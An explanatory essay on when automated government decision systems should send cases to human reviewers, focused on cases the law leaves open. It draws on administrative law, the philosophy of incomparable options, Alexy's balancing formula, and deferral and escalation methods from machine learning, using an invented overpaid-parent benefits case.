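# Sending Normatively Indeterminate Cases from Automated Systems to Human Reviewers

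## What it means to send a case from a machine to a person

An automated decision system is software that decides cases about people, or proposes decisions, using fixed rules or a trained model, which is a program that has learned patterns from past cases. Governments use these systems to assess benefit claims, sort applications by difficulty and estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Many of the systems involve a reviewer, a person who receives escalated or appealed cases and can decide them. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a reviewer before the decision takes effect. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from what the system proposed.

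Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, software counts as an automated decision system if it assists or replaces human judgment. A program that checks whether an applicant is at least 18, where a regulation plainly sets that age, does not count. But the category does include a program that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine itself defined, even if an officer makes every final decision. Including it seems right, because deciding which files are complicated influences whose file gets a careful look.

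Automated systems send cases to people for different reasons. Sometimes a fact is missing, and someone has to make a telephone call or look at a document to find it. Sometimes the file is complete, but the law or policy leaves more than one answer open. It is much less obvious what sending the case to a person achieves then.

### Three routes to a reviewer

A case can reach a reviewer because the system picked it out, because a person must sign off every case, or because the affected person objected afterwards. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), an American law article about computerised government, describes real examples of all three.

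In selective escalation, the system or its designer picks out certain cases or questions for a person. Florida's benefits software worked out eligibility and amounts, but it could not tell whether a family was suffering a "hardship" that justified cash aid beyond the state's time limit. A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided, and entered the answer into the program. The American "No Fly" list worked in a similar way, but for a question of fact. A program compared travellers' names with the list, and an airline employee or federal official looked at the matches to decide whether each traveller was the person listed.

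Sending only selected cases to reviewers uses their limited time where software does badly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey of how law already places people in automated decisions, describes one such role as situational correction, in which a person corrects an answer that is fine for most people but wrong in this case. In its example, a program estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate. The approach fails when an unusual case looks routine to the software, because no reviewer then sees it.

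Mandatory sign-off removes that problem by sending every case to a person. In Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, Citron found benefits systems that produced recommendations for caseworkers to review before issuing the final decision. This is also escalation, with an escalation rate (the share of cases that a system passes to reviewers) of 100 per cent. Agencies adopt it to catch mistakes and to make somebody answerable for each decision.

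Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system, MIDAS, that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and, if no reply came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No person was involved in these steps. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had been involved. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. Reviewers seem to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and nearly half of the accusations involving a reviewer were still wrong. Requiring a person to sign off on every determination also spreads reviewers' attention thinly, which encourages rubber-stamping, the approval of an output without judging the case.

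The third route is appeal, in which a person reviews a case after the system has decided it. Citron's example comes from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. If a clinic billed for twelve treatments where state policy normally covered ten, the software paid for ten without checking whether the circumstances were exceptional. The clinic could then request a review. People who appeal can raise matters that neither the programmer nor the agency thought to ask about, and the process takes staff time only when somebody objects.

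Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, make a similar distinction in European law between a person who is part of the decision and a person who is available only on request. They find that the law requires human involvement for two purposes. One is contestability, which means that people should be able to dispute decisions that affect them. The other, which they consider more important, is accountability, which means that organisations remain responsible for the actions of the software they use. Appeal serves contestability most directly, but it requires the affected person to learn of the decision, understand it and have the energy to fight it. The people in Michigan who never opened the questionnaire were in no position to do this.

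### The overpaid parent

An invented case makes the routes easier to compare. A benefits agency has overpaid a parent 3,000 euros, entirely through its own error. The statute requires the agency to recover the money unless recovery would be "unreasonable". Nobody disputes the facts. Recovery would return public money and treat the parent the same as others who have had to repay overpayments, but it would put the family's livelihood at risk.

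"Recovery" and "waiver" have fairly standard meanings in such cases. The National Employment Law Project (2023), an American workers' rights organisation, defines recovery as the state's action to collect an overpayment, and a waiver as the state's decision to give up its right to collect. A waiver leaves the finding of overpayment in place, so the parent need not claim to have been entitled to the money. The law has already settled that the parent was not, and the agency has only to decide whether to insist on repayment.

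Real statutes and regulations contain words just as open as "unreasonable". Under the US Social Security Administration's regulation *Against equity and good conscience; defined*, the agency does not reclaim money when doing so would be against equity and good conscience. In one of the regulation's examples, a man gave up his job after the agency awarded him benefits. Three years later the award turned out to be the agency's mistake, and at his age he could neither get the job back nor find another. Recovering the money would be against equity and good conscience because he had given up a valuable right. The example settles his case and any others very like it. But suppose another recipient gave up nothing comparable and spent the money on rent and food. An official would still have to decide whether that counts for as much as a lost job.

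Agencies can narrow the problem by deciding some situations in advance. The US Department of Labor allows states to use automated processing for "blanket waivers" of overpaid pandemic unemployment benefits, but only in the scenarios its guidance describes. The Department has already judged that a waiver is acceptable in those scenarios, so the software only has to find the people who fit them.

If the parent's case fits no such list, the route to a reviewer affects when a person sees the case and what has already happened by then. Under selective escalation, the system calculates the debt, detects that the agency caused it, and holds back the demand until a caseworker has reviewed the case. Under mandatory sign-off, the caseworker approves or overrides a proposal the system has already made, such as "recover 3,000 euros". On appeal, the review happens after the demand has gone out, and the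 parent may have spent months worrying about it.

It is realistic for a person to wait that many months for a reviewer who agrees with them. The Massachusetts Board of Review's *Board of Review Decision 334-FHK6-VMT6* concerns a woman who asked the state to waive an overpayment on an unemployment claim dating from January 2020. The state refused in November 2024, and an examiner upheld the refusal in November 2025 after a hearing. The Board then reversed the examiner's decision. The decision does not show whether automation was involved.

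On every route, the person reviewing the parent's case has the same facts as the machine and must decide whether the same word, "unreasonable", applies to them, so more investigation would not help.

### From the French data law to Citron

Laws have required human involvement in certain decisions since at least the 1970s. The French data law is dated 6 January 1978, according to the *1er rapport annuel* (1980) of the CNIL, the authority that the law created. Article 2, in the final text of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), forbade courts to base any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Public bodies and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis of a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning that a machine had applied to them. Article 15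 of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions, for instance for contracts, if the person could put their point of view. Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000) traced the article to the French law and to the European Commission's worries that people would lose their influence over decisions about them and that officials would give the machine's output too much weight. Bygrave read "solely" to cover decisions that an official formally makes but does not actively assess, since otherwise a signature would be enough to escape the rule. Article 15 had little effect in practice, and Lazcoz and de Hert describe it as rarely enforced and easy to circumvent. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection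 Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced it.

Both of those laws dealt with machines that profile people. A program that calculates the parent's debt and demands repayment arguably doesn't evaluate anyone's character or conduct, so neither law would probably have covered the 3,000 euros. Citron, writing from the perspective of administrative law, asked what sort of legal norm the software was applying. A rule, such as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour, fixes the outcome for a given set of facts in advance. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the decision-maker to judge the facts afterwards. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, and they make it harder for an official to favour someone likeable. Standards fit the outcome to the circumstances and oblige officials to state what they weighed.

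Citron argued that software always applies rules, because the programmer has decided in advance what follows from which facts. An agency that automates a policy has therefore chosen to govern by rules, even if no one noticed the choice, and the savings from automation push agencies to do so even where a standard would serve people better. Citron did not object to automation where consistency matters more than discretion, but held that "decisions best addressed with standards should not be automated." The signs of such a decision are a statute under which an official "may" do something, a provision for extenuating circumstances, or an undefined term that requires the official to weigh conflicting norms. "Unreasonable" is such a term. An agency could program the software to waive every debt of a family below some income, but it would then have replaced the legislature's standard with its own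 rule.

Citron anticipated the objection that taking the machine away may bring back an official's prejudice or whim, and granted that prejudiced officials would harm one group more consistently than a programmer's distortions of policy would. Citron proposed designing the software to list the factors to consider and require officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. That would make it easier to see how an official handled the parent's case, but two conscientious officials could still disagree about it.

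One premise of the argument, that software cannot apply a standard, is now a poor reason for sending the case to a person. The Canadian guide now counts generative AI among the technologies it covers, and a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, can read the parent's file and write a fluent argument for recovery or for a waiver without a programmer having fixed the answer beforehand. A better reason would have to concern who has the right to decide and what the parent can expect from whoever does.

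The decision's legitimacy is at stake, meaning whether the decider had the right to make it and whether those affected have reason to accept it. People's beliefs about whether a decision is legitimate, called perceived legitimacy, can be wrong. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the people now placed in automated decisions are there as "stand-ins", to show that something has been done about the risks of automation, whether or not they reduce those risks. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), find it unclear whether the mere presence of a person in European procedures brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

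Suppose a caseworker reads the parent's file, considers it properly and decides that the 3,000 euros must be repaid. A colleague with the same file might lawfully have waived the debt. Does the caseworker's decision give the parent a reason to accept the outcome that an automated decision would not have given, or does it only make the outcome seem more acceptable?

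## Cases that the applicable norms do not settle

The caseworker who demands repayment and the colleague who would have waived the debt can both be right only if the law leaves the parent's case open. Such a case is normatively indeterminate, which means that the applicable norms permit more than one answer even when the decider knows all the facts, including how likely each outcome is. The applicable norms are the ones that bind the decider. For a caseworker, they include the statute, regulations, court rulings and the agency's binding policies.

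Whether a case is indeterminate depends on which norms apply to it. If the agency adopted a binding policy of waiving every debt its own errors caused, the parent's case would have one answer, even though the word "unreasonable" would be no clearer. Even in an indeterminate case, the norms rule out some outcomes and some reasons. The caseworker may recover the 3,000 euros or waive them, but may not demand 6,000 or decide based on the parent's surname.

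### Four conditions that resemble it

A caseworker can be stuck for reasons other than gaps in the norms. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) suggests testing whether a choice would still be difficult for someone who knew all the relevant facts and values. Choosing between two shares fails this test, because anyone who knew which would earn more would buy it.

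Factual uncertainty is the easiest condition to distinguish from normative indeterminacy. If the agency doesn't know whether the parent has savings, a bank statement would resolve the difficulty. Recovery would plainly be reasonable if the parent had 20,000 euros in the bank, and plainly unreasonable if the parent had nothing and recovery would likely lead to eviction.

Vague wording is hard to separate from indeterminacy because it can leave a case open. If a statute forbids recovering a debt from families with "young children" and a parent's only child is nine, the word "young" may not settle the case. But the same word does settle other cases, since a newborn is a young child on any reading. A case can also be open under clear wording. "The agency may waive the debt" contains no vague term, but it leaves the decision to the caseworker.

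Disagreement between people is an imperfect signal for software that tries to recognise cases the norms do not settle. Two caseworkers might disagree about the parent only because one of them has overlooked a court ruling that forbids recovery in such cases. Conversely, a whole office might recover every such debt out of habit, although the law leaves each case open.

Finally, a caseworker may be unsure which moral view is right. One view holds that people must return public money to which they were never entitled, whatever the hardship. Another holds that the state must never endanger a family's livelihood to correct its own mistake. Either view would give the caseworker a definite answer. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) treats moral uncertainty and moral disagreement as separate from the problem at issue here, which could remain even if both were solved. A caseworker may be sure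 that repayment and livelihood both matter and still find neither option better than the other.

### The small-improvement test

When neither option comes out ahead, the obvious thought is that they are equally good. Philosophers have a test for whether that is so. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences to the 1950s. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), sets the argument out in steps. Here they are for the overpaid parent, with reasonableness as the standard of comparison:

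1. Recovery is neither more nor less reasonable than a waiver.
2. Recovery with a month's delay before the first payment is slightly more reasonable than immediate recovery, because the family can plan and the state loses almost nothing.
3. Delayed recovery is still not more reasonable than a waiver.
4. If immediate recovery and a waiver were equally reasonable, anything more reasonable than immediate recovery would also be more reasonable than a waiver. Delayed recovery is not, so the two are not equally reasonable.
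5. A waiver is therefore neither better than recovery, nor worse, nor equally good.

The standard must stay the same throughout. Adding a free concert ticket would not improve recovery by that standard, since concert tickets have no bearing on whether collecting a debt is reasonable. The improvement also has to be large enough to notice. If a month's delay is too slight, two months will do, provided that recovery still isn't more reasonable than the waiver.

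The argument is valid, so any doubt must concern its premises, especially the judgment that neither option is better. Someone who cannot see which option is better may wrongly conclude that neither is. Chang answers with examples in which ignorance seems impossible, such as judgments about how things taste to you. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. A dollop of cream then improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet.

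A caseworker has no such authority over what is reasonable to do with public money. For cases like that, Chang relies on practical certainty, meaning enough confidence to act on, given what is at stake. Someone who is fairly sure they switched off the kitchen light does not go back to check, because a mistake would only add to the electricity bill. But Chang accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, such as a family's livelihood. The test is therefore less secure for officials' decisions than for minor personal choices such as which pudding to have.

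### Rival explanations

Suppose the caseworker's judgments are nonetheless correct. Philosophers disagree about what explains them.

Raz concluded that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. He did not think this made choice irrational, because there are good reasons for both recovery and a waiver, and either set is enough to justify acting on it. Chang objects that if the reasons for two options do not compare, they cannot guide the choice between them, and a person can only "plump" for one. Yet people deliberate about hard choices and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose one option.

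Chang's own explanation is parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Unlike equally good options, they differ in value, but the difference favours neither. Weights cannot differ in this way, because if two weights are unequal, one is heavier. Chang sees no reason why justice or beauty should behave like weight.

The main argument that such options are comparable uses the creativity of Michelangelo and Mozart as its example. It starts with a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Since that last sculptor is worse than Mozart, the two are comparable. If a small step in one respect can never turn comparable things into incomparable ones, then every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.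 Several philosophers reject the argument. Its assumption about small steps does look uncomfortably like the reasoning that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), John Broome thinks that we need no new relation, because "better than" is vague. There are many acceptable ways to make it precise. Recovery is better on some and a waiver is better on others, so neither is definitely better. Broome once supported this view with the collapsing principle, a general principle about comparisons, but now accepts that it has counterexamples and relies more on a puzzle about sequences of choices.

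A caseworker might refuse a parent a waiver and order recovery, then reconsider a month later and grant the only waiver still available, which carries a charge of 100 euros. The parent would then have a worse waiver than the one the caseworker first refused. If waiver and recovery were incomparable or on a par, each decision might have been acceptable, and it would be hard to say what went wrong. On Broome's view, one of the decisions was definitely a mistake, although there may be no fact about which. This is because, however we make "better" precise, either the free waiver was better than recovery or recovery was better than the waiver with a charge.

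Chang replies in the same collection that vagueness is a different kind of problem. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and nothing remains to discuss. But if a teacher stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, the question of how the paintings compare is as open as before. This seems right about the morality of the parent's case but less convincing about the law. A court with the necessary authority can stipulate that recovering more than 2,500 euros is "unreasonable", and that closes the legal question, even if people still argue about whether the line is fair.

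Epistemicists hold that one option is better but that we cannot tell which. A waiver might be slightly better than both recovery and delayed recovery, with differences too small for anyone to detect. Wang calls this a minority position. It is difficult to refute, because we could not distinguish a case with a hidden best answer from a case with none. If it is true, the parent's case is not normatively indeterminate, and the law that requires the caseworker to do what is reasonable has one correct application that nobody can find.

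In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) define "better" in terms of what it is permissible to prefer. Often several criteria matter and there is no fixed way to weigh them against each other, so each acceptable set of weights produces its own ranking. One option is better than another if it comes higher in every permissible ranking. If the order of the two differs between permissible rankings, they are incommensurable.

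Suppose there are ten permissible ways to weigh public money, equal treatment and the family's livelihood, and recovery ranks above a waiver on five of them. A month's delay might raise the count to six. Delayed recovery is better than immediate recovery on all ten, but it is still not better than a waiver. The small-improvement test detects this pattern. The proposal also allows for degrees. If recovery ranked above a waiver on nine of the ten, Hájek and Rabinowicz would call it "almost better", and a caseworker could reasonably lean towards it with a little hesitation. The proposal cannot supply the list of permissible rankings. A benefits agency has to derive that list from the statute and its purposes, and lawyers disagree about what belongs on it.

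Philosophers often reserve "indeterminacy" for vagueness. Normative indeterminacy is broader and covers any case in which the norms allow more than one answer, whatever the reason. If recovery and a waiver are on a par or incomparable, or if the permissible rankings disagree, a law that requires only the more reasonable option allows either. On Broome's account, however, the parent's case is still borderline, because neither decision is definitely allowed or definitely forbidden.

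### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Legal philosophers had a version of this dispute long before benefits decisions were automated. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that general rules have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but perhaps not an electric toy car. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they cannot decide in advance what to do about each. When an unforeseen case arises, existing law does not contain the answer, and a judge must choose between the competing interests. Hart thought that judges then make new law, though they do so within limits and should give general reasons, as a conscientious legislator would.

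On this view, a legislature that writes "unreasonable" has decided that the agency should recover from a rich parent and should not make a family homeless. It has left the cases between these extremes for others to decide.

Ronald Dworkin replied, most fully in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), that Hart had left out most of the law. Law also contains principles, which have weight without dictating an outcome. Dworkin's best-known example is an American case from 1889, in which a young man murdered his grandfather and then claimed the inheritance. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused the claim on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. On his view, a judge in a hard case should look for the set of principles that best fits and justifies the statutes and precedents as a whole, and decide as those principles require. Dworkin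 imagined a judge called Hercules with unlimited time and ability to do this, and held that real judges look for the same thing, though they do it less well.

If Hart is right, the losing side in a hard case loses because of a rule that did not exist at the time of the events. Dworkin thought this was unfair because litigants are entitled to the decision that existing law supports. He also insisted that failing to find an answer proves only that we are uncertain, so the claim that no answer exists needs a separate argument.

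Applying Dworkin's method to the parent's case would mean studying how the rest of benefits law treats official mistakes. The American regulation that protects a man who gave up his job because of a mistaken award suggests a principle that people should not suffer for relying on the state. A similar principle in the parent's legal system might support a waiver if the parent spent the money on rent in good faith. This kind of study would probably resolve many cases that seem unsettled to a busy caseworker.

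It is less clear that they all would. If one theory of benefits law fits the precedents slightly better and another is morally more attractive, Hercules has to say which is better overall, and we can run the small-improvement test again on the two theories. The legal philosopher John Finnis made this kind of objection to Dworkin in the 1980s. Dworkin allowed that ties were possible but expected them to be very rare in a developed legal system. That might hold for appeal courts with centuries of precedent, but it seems optimistic for a benefits office applying one open word to thousands of households.

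### Alexy's formula and what follows from a tie

Proportionality is a test that many courts use to decide whether the state may interfere with a right for the sake of another aim. The measure must help achieve the aim, there must be no equally effective measure that interferes less with the right, and the harm to the right must not outweigh the benefit to the aim.

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has written the weighing as arithmetic. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives the following formula for two principles, i and j, that pull in opposite directions:

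Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Iᵢ is how severely the measure would interfere with principle i, and Iⱼ is how severely omitting the measure would interfere with principle j. Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the principles' abstract weights, meaning their importance apart from any particular case. Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Alexy grades interference as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 for an assumption that is certain, ½ for one that is plausible and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false. Principle i prevails if the result is above 1, principle j prevails if it is below 1, and a result of exactly 1 is a tie.

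One of Alexy's examples concerns a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and later used a demeaning word for disabled people. A regional court ordered the magazine to pay 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, which counts as 4 in Alexy's formula. It considered "born murderer" at most a moderate harm to the officer, which counts as 2, because the magazine gave many public figures joke titles of that sort. The result is 4/2 = 2, so free expression prevailed. The demeaning word was a serious harm, so the result is 4/4 = 1, and the court let the regional court's decision on that word stand.

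For the parent, let i be the family's livelihood and j the public interest in recovering money and treating people equally. Suppose their abstract weights are equal and cancel out. Repayment by instalments would strain the family but would not make it lose its home, so the interference with i is moderate. A waiver would cost the treasury little but would be unfair to people who have repaid similar debts, so the interference with j is also moderate.

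| Version of the case | Harm to livelihood | Reliability | Cost of a waiver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments strain the family | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1: tie |
| Recovery causes an eviction | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2: waive |
| The parent has ample savings | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½: recover |
| The strain is only plausible | 2 | ½ | 2 | ½: recover |

The caseworker in the top row already knows all the facts, so more evidence cannot break the tie. The last row differs only in that the hardship is less certain, and better evidence would restore the tie.

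Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* concludes that in a tie the state has discretion to take the measure or refrain from it. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reasons similarly that an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs the aim, which it doesn't in a tie. A court applying this test could neither forbid nor require the agency to recover the 3,000 euros.

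Alexy mainly had legislatures in mind, and whether a caseworker has the same freedom depends on the statute and on administrative law. The statute in the parent's case requires recovery "unless" it would be unreasonable. A court might read this to mean that recovery is unreasonable only when the harm to the family outweighs the public interest. If the two were equal, the parent would then have to repay, and the case would no longer be indeterminate. The case remains indeterminate only if no court has ruled this way and "unreasonable" leaves the caseworker free to decide either way.

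A tie may also mean only that the scale is too coarse to show which side weighs more. On three grades, a month's delay leaves the hardship "moderate", so delayed recovery ties with a waiver just as immediate recovery did. Alexy also describes a nine-grade scale, with values from 1 to 256, on which the hardship might count as the upper end of moderate (32) and the cost of a waiver as the middle (16). The ratio would then be 2, which breaks the tie. But Alexy doubts that finer scales are always usable, because the numbers stand for judgments that officials must be able to justify in words, and nobody can explain what a "seriously slightly moderate" hardship would be.

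### Finding an answer or choosing one

If a right answer exists, the reviewer's job is to find it. Two caseworkers who reach different decisions about the parent cannot both be right, and one of them has denied someone what they were owed. More time, better training and a second opinion should all help. An agency could in principle measure how often reviewers are right, and if an automated system were right more often, this would no longer be a reason to send cases to reviewers.

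If no right answer exists, the reviewer's job is to choose. Reviewers can still make mistakes, such as ignoring the family's rent or picking an option that the law rules out. But among the options that the law leaves open, none is more accurate than another, so a second caseworker who decides differently has not corrected the first. A coin toss could also settle the choice. Chang thinks that people can do better by committing themselves to one option, but whether one person may do that on another's behalf is a separate question.

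A caseworker looking at the parent's file usually cannot tell which of these situations applies. A caseworker who searches for an answer that does not exist wastes some time and may wrongly write in the decision that the law required the outcome. If the caseworker treats the case as open when the law required a waiver, the parent pays 3,000 euros that the agency had no right to collect.

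## How a system can recognise such a case

Selective escalation works only if the software or its designer picks out the right cases, and even an experienced caseworker may be unable to do that. Engineers have a well-tested method for choosing which cases to send to a person, but they developed it for cases where the software might get the answer wrong.

### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

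The method goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Under Chow's rule, the system escalates a case when its confidence falls below a threshold set by the penalty for review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review carries a penalty of 0.2 and a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, so the system decides alone only if its confidence is above 0.8.

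The same calculation works in money. If a wrong decision does 400 euros of damage and a review costs 100, the threshold is 1 − 100/400, or 75 per cent. At 70 per cent confidence, the expected loss is 30 per cent of 400 euros, or 120 euros, so the review is cheaper. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold costs less on average, provided the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the model overstates its confidence by ten points, the system in effect applies a threshold of 65 per cent and keeps cases it should escalate.

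Chow's rule assigns a loss to review but leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes, which a later method, learning to defer, includes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to predict answers and a second function to assign each case to the model or the expert. The system escalates a case when the model's expected loss is greater than the reviewer's expected loss plus the loss assigned to review. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as 0.1, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time on some type of case. If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected loss from review is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, against 0.3 for the model, so the case goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer is right only 75 per cent of the time, the expected loss from review is 0.35, so the model handles the case. Training the two functions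 together also lets the model specialise in the cases that experts handle badly.

Confidence thresholds work well where answers can be checked. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had a cheap model judge which of two AI-written responses was better, and passed its less confident verdicts to the far more expensive GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, the system escalated 31 per cent and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 per cent of the fee. The second judge was a model, but a system could refer cases to a person in the same way. The cheap model was more likely to be confidently wrong when the worse response had the more elaborate style, so its confidence was a poorer guide in those cases.

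### No correct answer to predict

Both methods assume that each case has a correct answer, which engineers call its label. Mozannar and Sontag count an error whenever the model's or the expert's answer differs from the label. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe a true relationship between the features of a case and its outcome, which the model is meant to approximate. They accept that cases with identical features can have different outcomes, and suggest that some features may be missing from the data. But nothing is missing from the overpaid parent's file, and if the law does not settle the case, there is no correct outcome for the model to approximate.

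In practice, an agency would use its caseworkers' past decisions as labels. Suppose the caseworkers recovered the money in half of the cases like the parent's and waived it in the other half. A model trained on those decisions would have 50 per cent confidence in either outcome, and the system would escalate the case under Chow's rule. That is a good result, but the model would have the same confidence about a parent whose savings nobody had checked.

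Learning to defer gives the opposite result. If caseworkers split evenly and nothing in the file predicts their choice, a reviewer will match the recorded decision only half the time. The reviewer's expected loss is then 0.5, the same as the model's, so the added cost of review leads the system to keep the case. If the split is 70 to 30 in favour of recovery, the model can match the record 70 per cent of the time by always choosing recovery. A reviewer who varies as the office does will match it only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so the model appears more accurate even though the question has no correct answer.

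If the office recovered nearly every such debt out of habit, the model would predict recovery with near certainty, and neither method would escalate the case.

### Scores, Pareto fronts and entropy

Wang argues that better labels would not be enough, because developers design decision software to find the best option, and incommensurable options have no best one. The usual technique scores each option on each aim and adds the scores using fixed weights. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, recovery might score 8 on public interest and 3 on the family's livelihood, while a waiver scores 3 and 8. With equal weights, both total 5.5. If recovery improves slightly, to 8.5 on public interest, its total rises to 5.75 and it ranks first. In the small-improvement test, equal options behave this way. Different weights would not help, because one total is always higher unless the two tie, and a small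 gain always breaks a tie.

Close totals alone are not a good reason to escalate a case. Immediate recovery scores 8 for the public and 3 for the family, while delayed recovery scores 8 and 3.4. The totals are only 0.2 apart, but delayed recovery is better for the family and no worse for the public, so no human needs to review the choice.

Another technique identifies the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one aim without a loss on another. Recovery and a waiver are both on it, but so are many pairs in which one option is obviously better. For example, evicting a family to collect the last five euros of a debt brings in slightly more public money than writing it off, so neither option beats the other on both aims. The front also includes options that are equally good, such as two mixtures of apples and oranges that a shopper likes equally. Wang points out that engineers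 mostly use Pareto fronts to discard bad options. In one study of how far donated livers should travel, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, identified those that others beat, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 90 to 10 has about 0.47. Wang notes that high entropy can come from missing facts or equally good options as well as from a hard choice.

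For a benefits agency, mistaking an open case for an exact tie between recovery and a waiver does less harm than mistaking it for an uncertain one. In a tie, the law would still allow either, and someone would still have to choose. But if the agency treats an open case as uncertain, a caseworker may spend weeks collecting bank statements that cannot help. Treating an uncertain case as open may lead the caseworker to make a value judgment when one bank statement would have settled the case.

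### An ensemble of permissible weightings

Wang's proposed solution draws on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when permissible rankings order them differently. The system would contain an ensemble, a group of scoring models that each use a different permissible set of weights. The system would rank one option above another only if all the models did, whereas most ensembles take a vote. If the models' rankings differed, the system would mark the choice as hard.

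Suppose the statute permits any weight on public interest from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to livelihood.

| Weight on public interest | Recovery (8 and 3) | Waiver (3 and 8) | Improved recovery (8.5 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The waiver scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and recovery scores higher at 0.6, so the system escalates the case. Raising recovery's public-interest score from 8 to 8.5 breaks the tie in the middle row, but the waiver still scores higher at 0.4. Recovery would need a public-interest score above 10.5 to score higher at every weight, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. Delayed recovery scores higher than immediate recovery at every weight, so the system would not send that comparison to a reviewer.

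The ensemble varies the weights and holds the facts fixed, so an agency could run it once for each plausible version of the facts to find out whether more evidence would help. If the parent turned out to have ample savings, recovery might score 7 on livelihood instead of 3, and would then win at every weight, so the agency should check the savings before asking anyone to weigh values. If the ensemble splits on every plausible version, more evidence will not settle the case.

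The main weakness is that the outcome depends on the chosen range of weights. If the designer sets it at 0.51 to 0.6 instead of 0.4 to 0.6, the result always favours recovery and no case like this parent's reaches a reviewer. Whoever derives the range from a statute whose only standard is "unreasonable" therefore decides which cases count as hard. The scores of 8 and 3 are also judgments. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept, without testing whether it is technically feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

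Language models may already contain something similar. They sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single ranking can explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained such inconsistencies better than a single one. But those rankings come from the models' training, and a benefits statute may not permit them.

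### Disagreement between people

A system could instead look for cases on which people disagree. If ten caseworkers decided the parent's file independently and a share p of them chose recovery, p(1 − p) would be a simple measure of their disagreement. It is 0.25 when they split evenly and 0.09 when only one dissents. But no agency can have ten caseworkers decide every file, so a model would have to predict the split.

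Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well language models predict disagreement between people on tasks such as labelling hate speech and judging which chatbot reply was more helpful. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the ordinary ones in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Longer reasoning did not help them, although ordinary models improved when they wrote out their reasoning first. It seems plausible that training on problems with a single right answer makes a model worse at detecting when people have good grounds to differ. The reasoning models were all from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and newer ones may do better.

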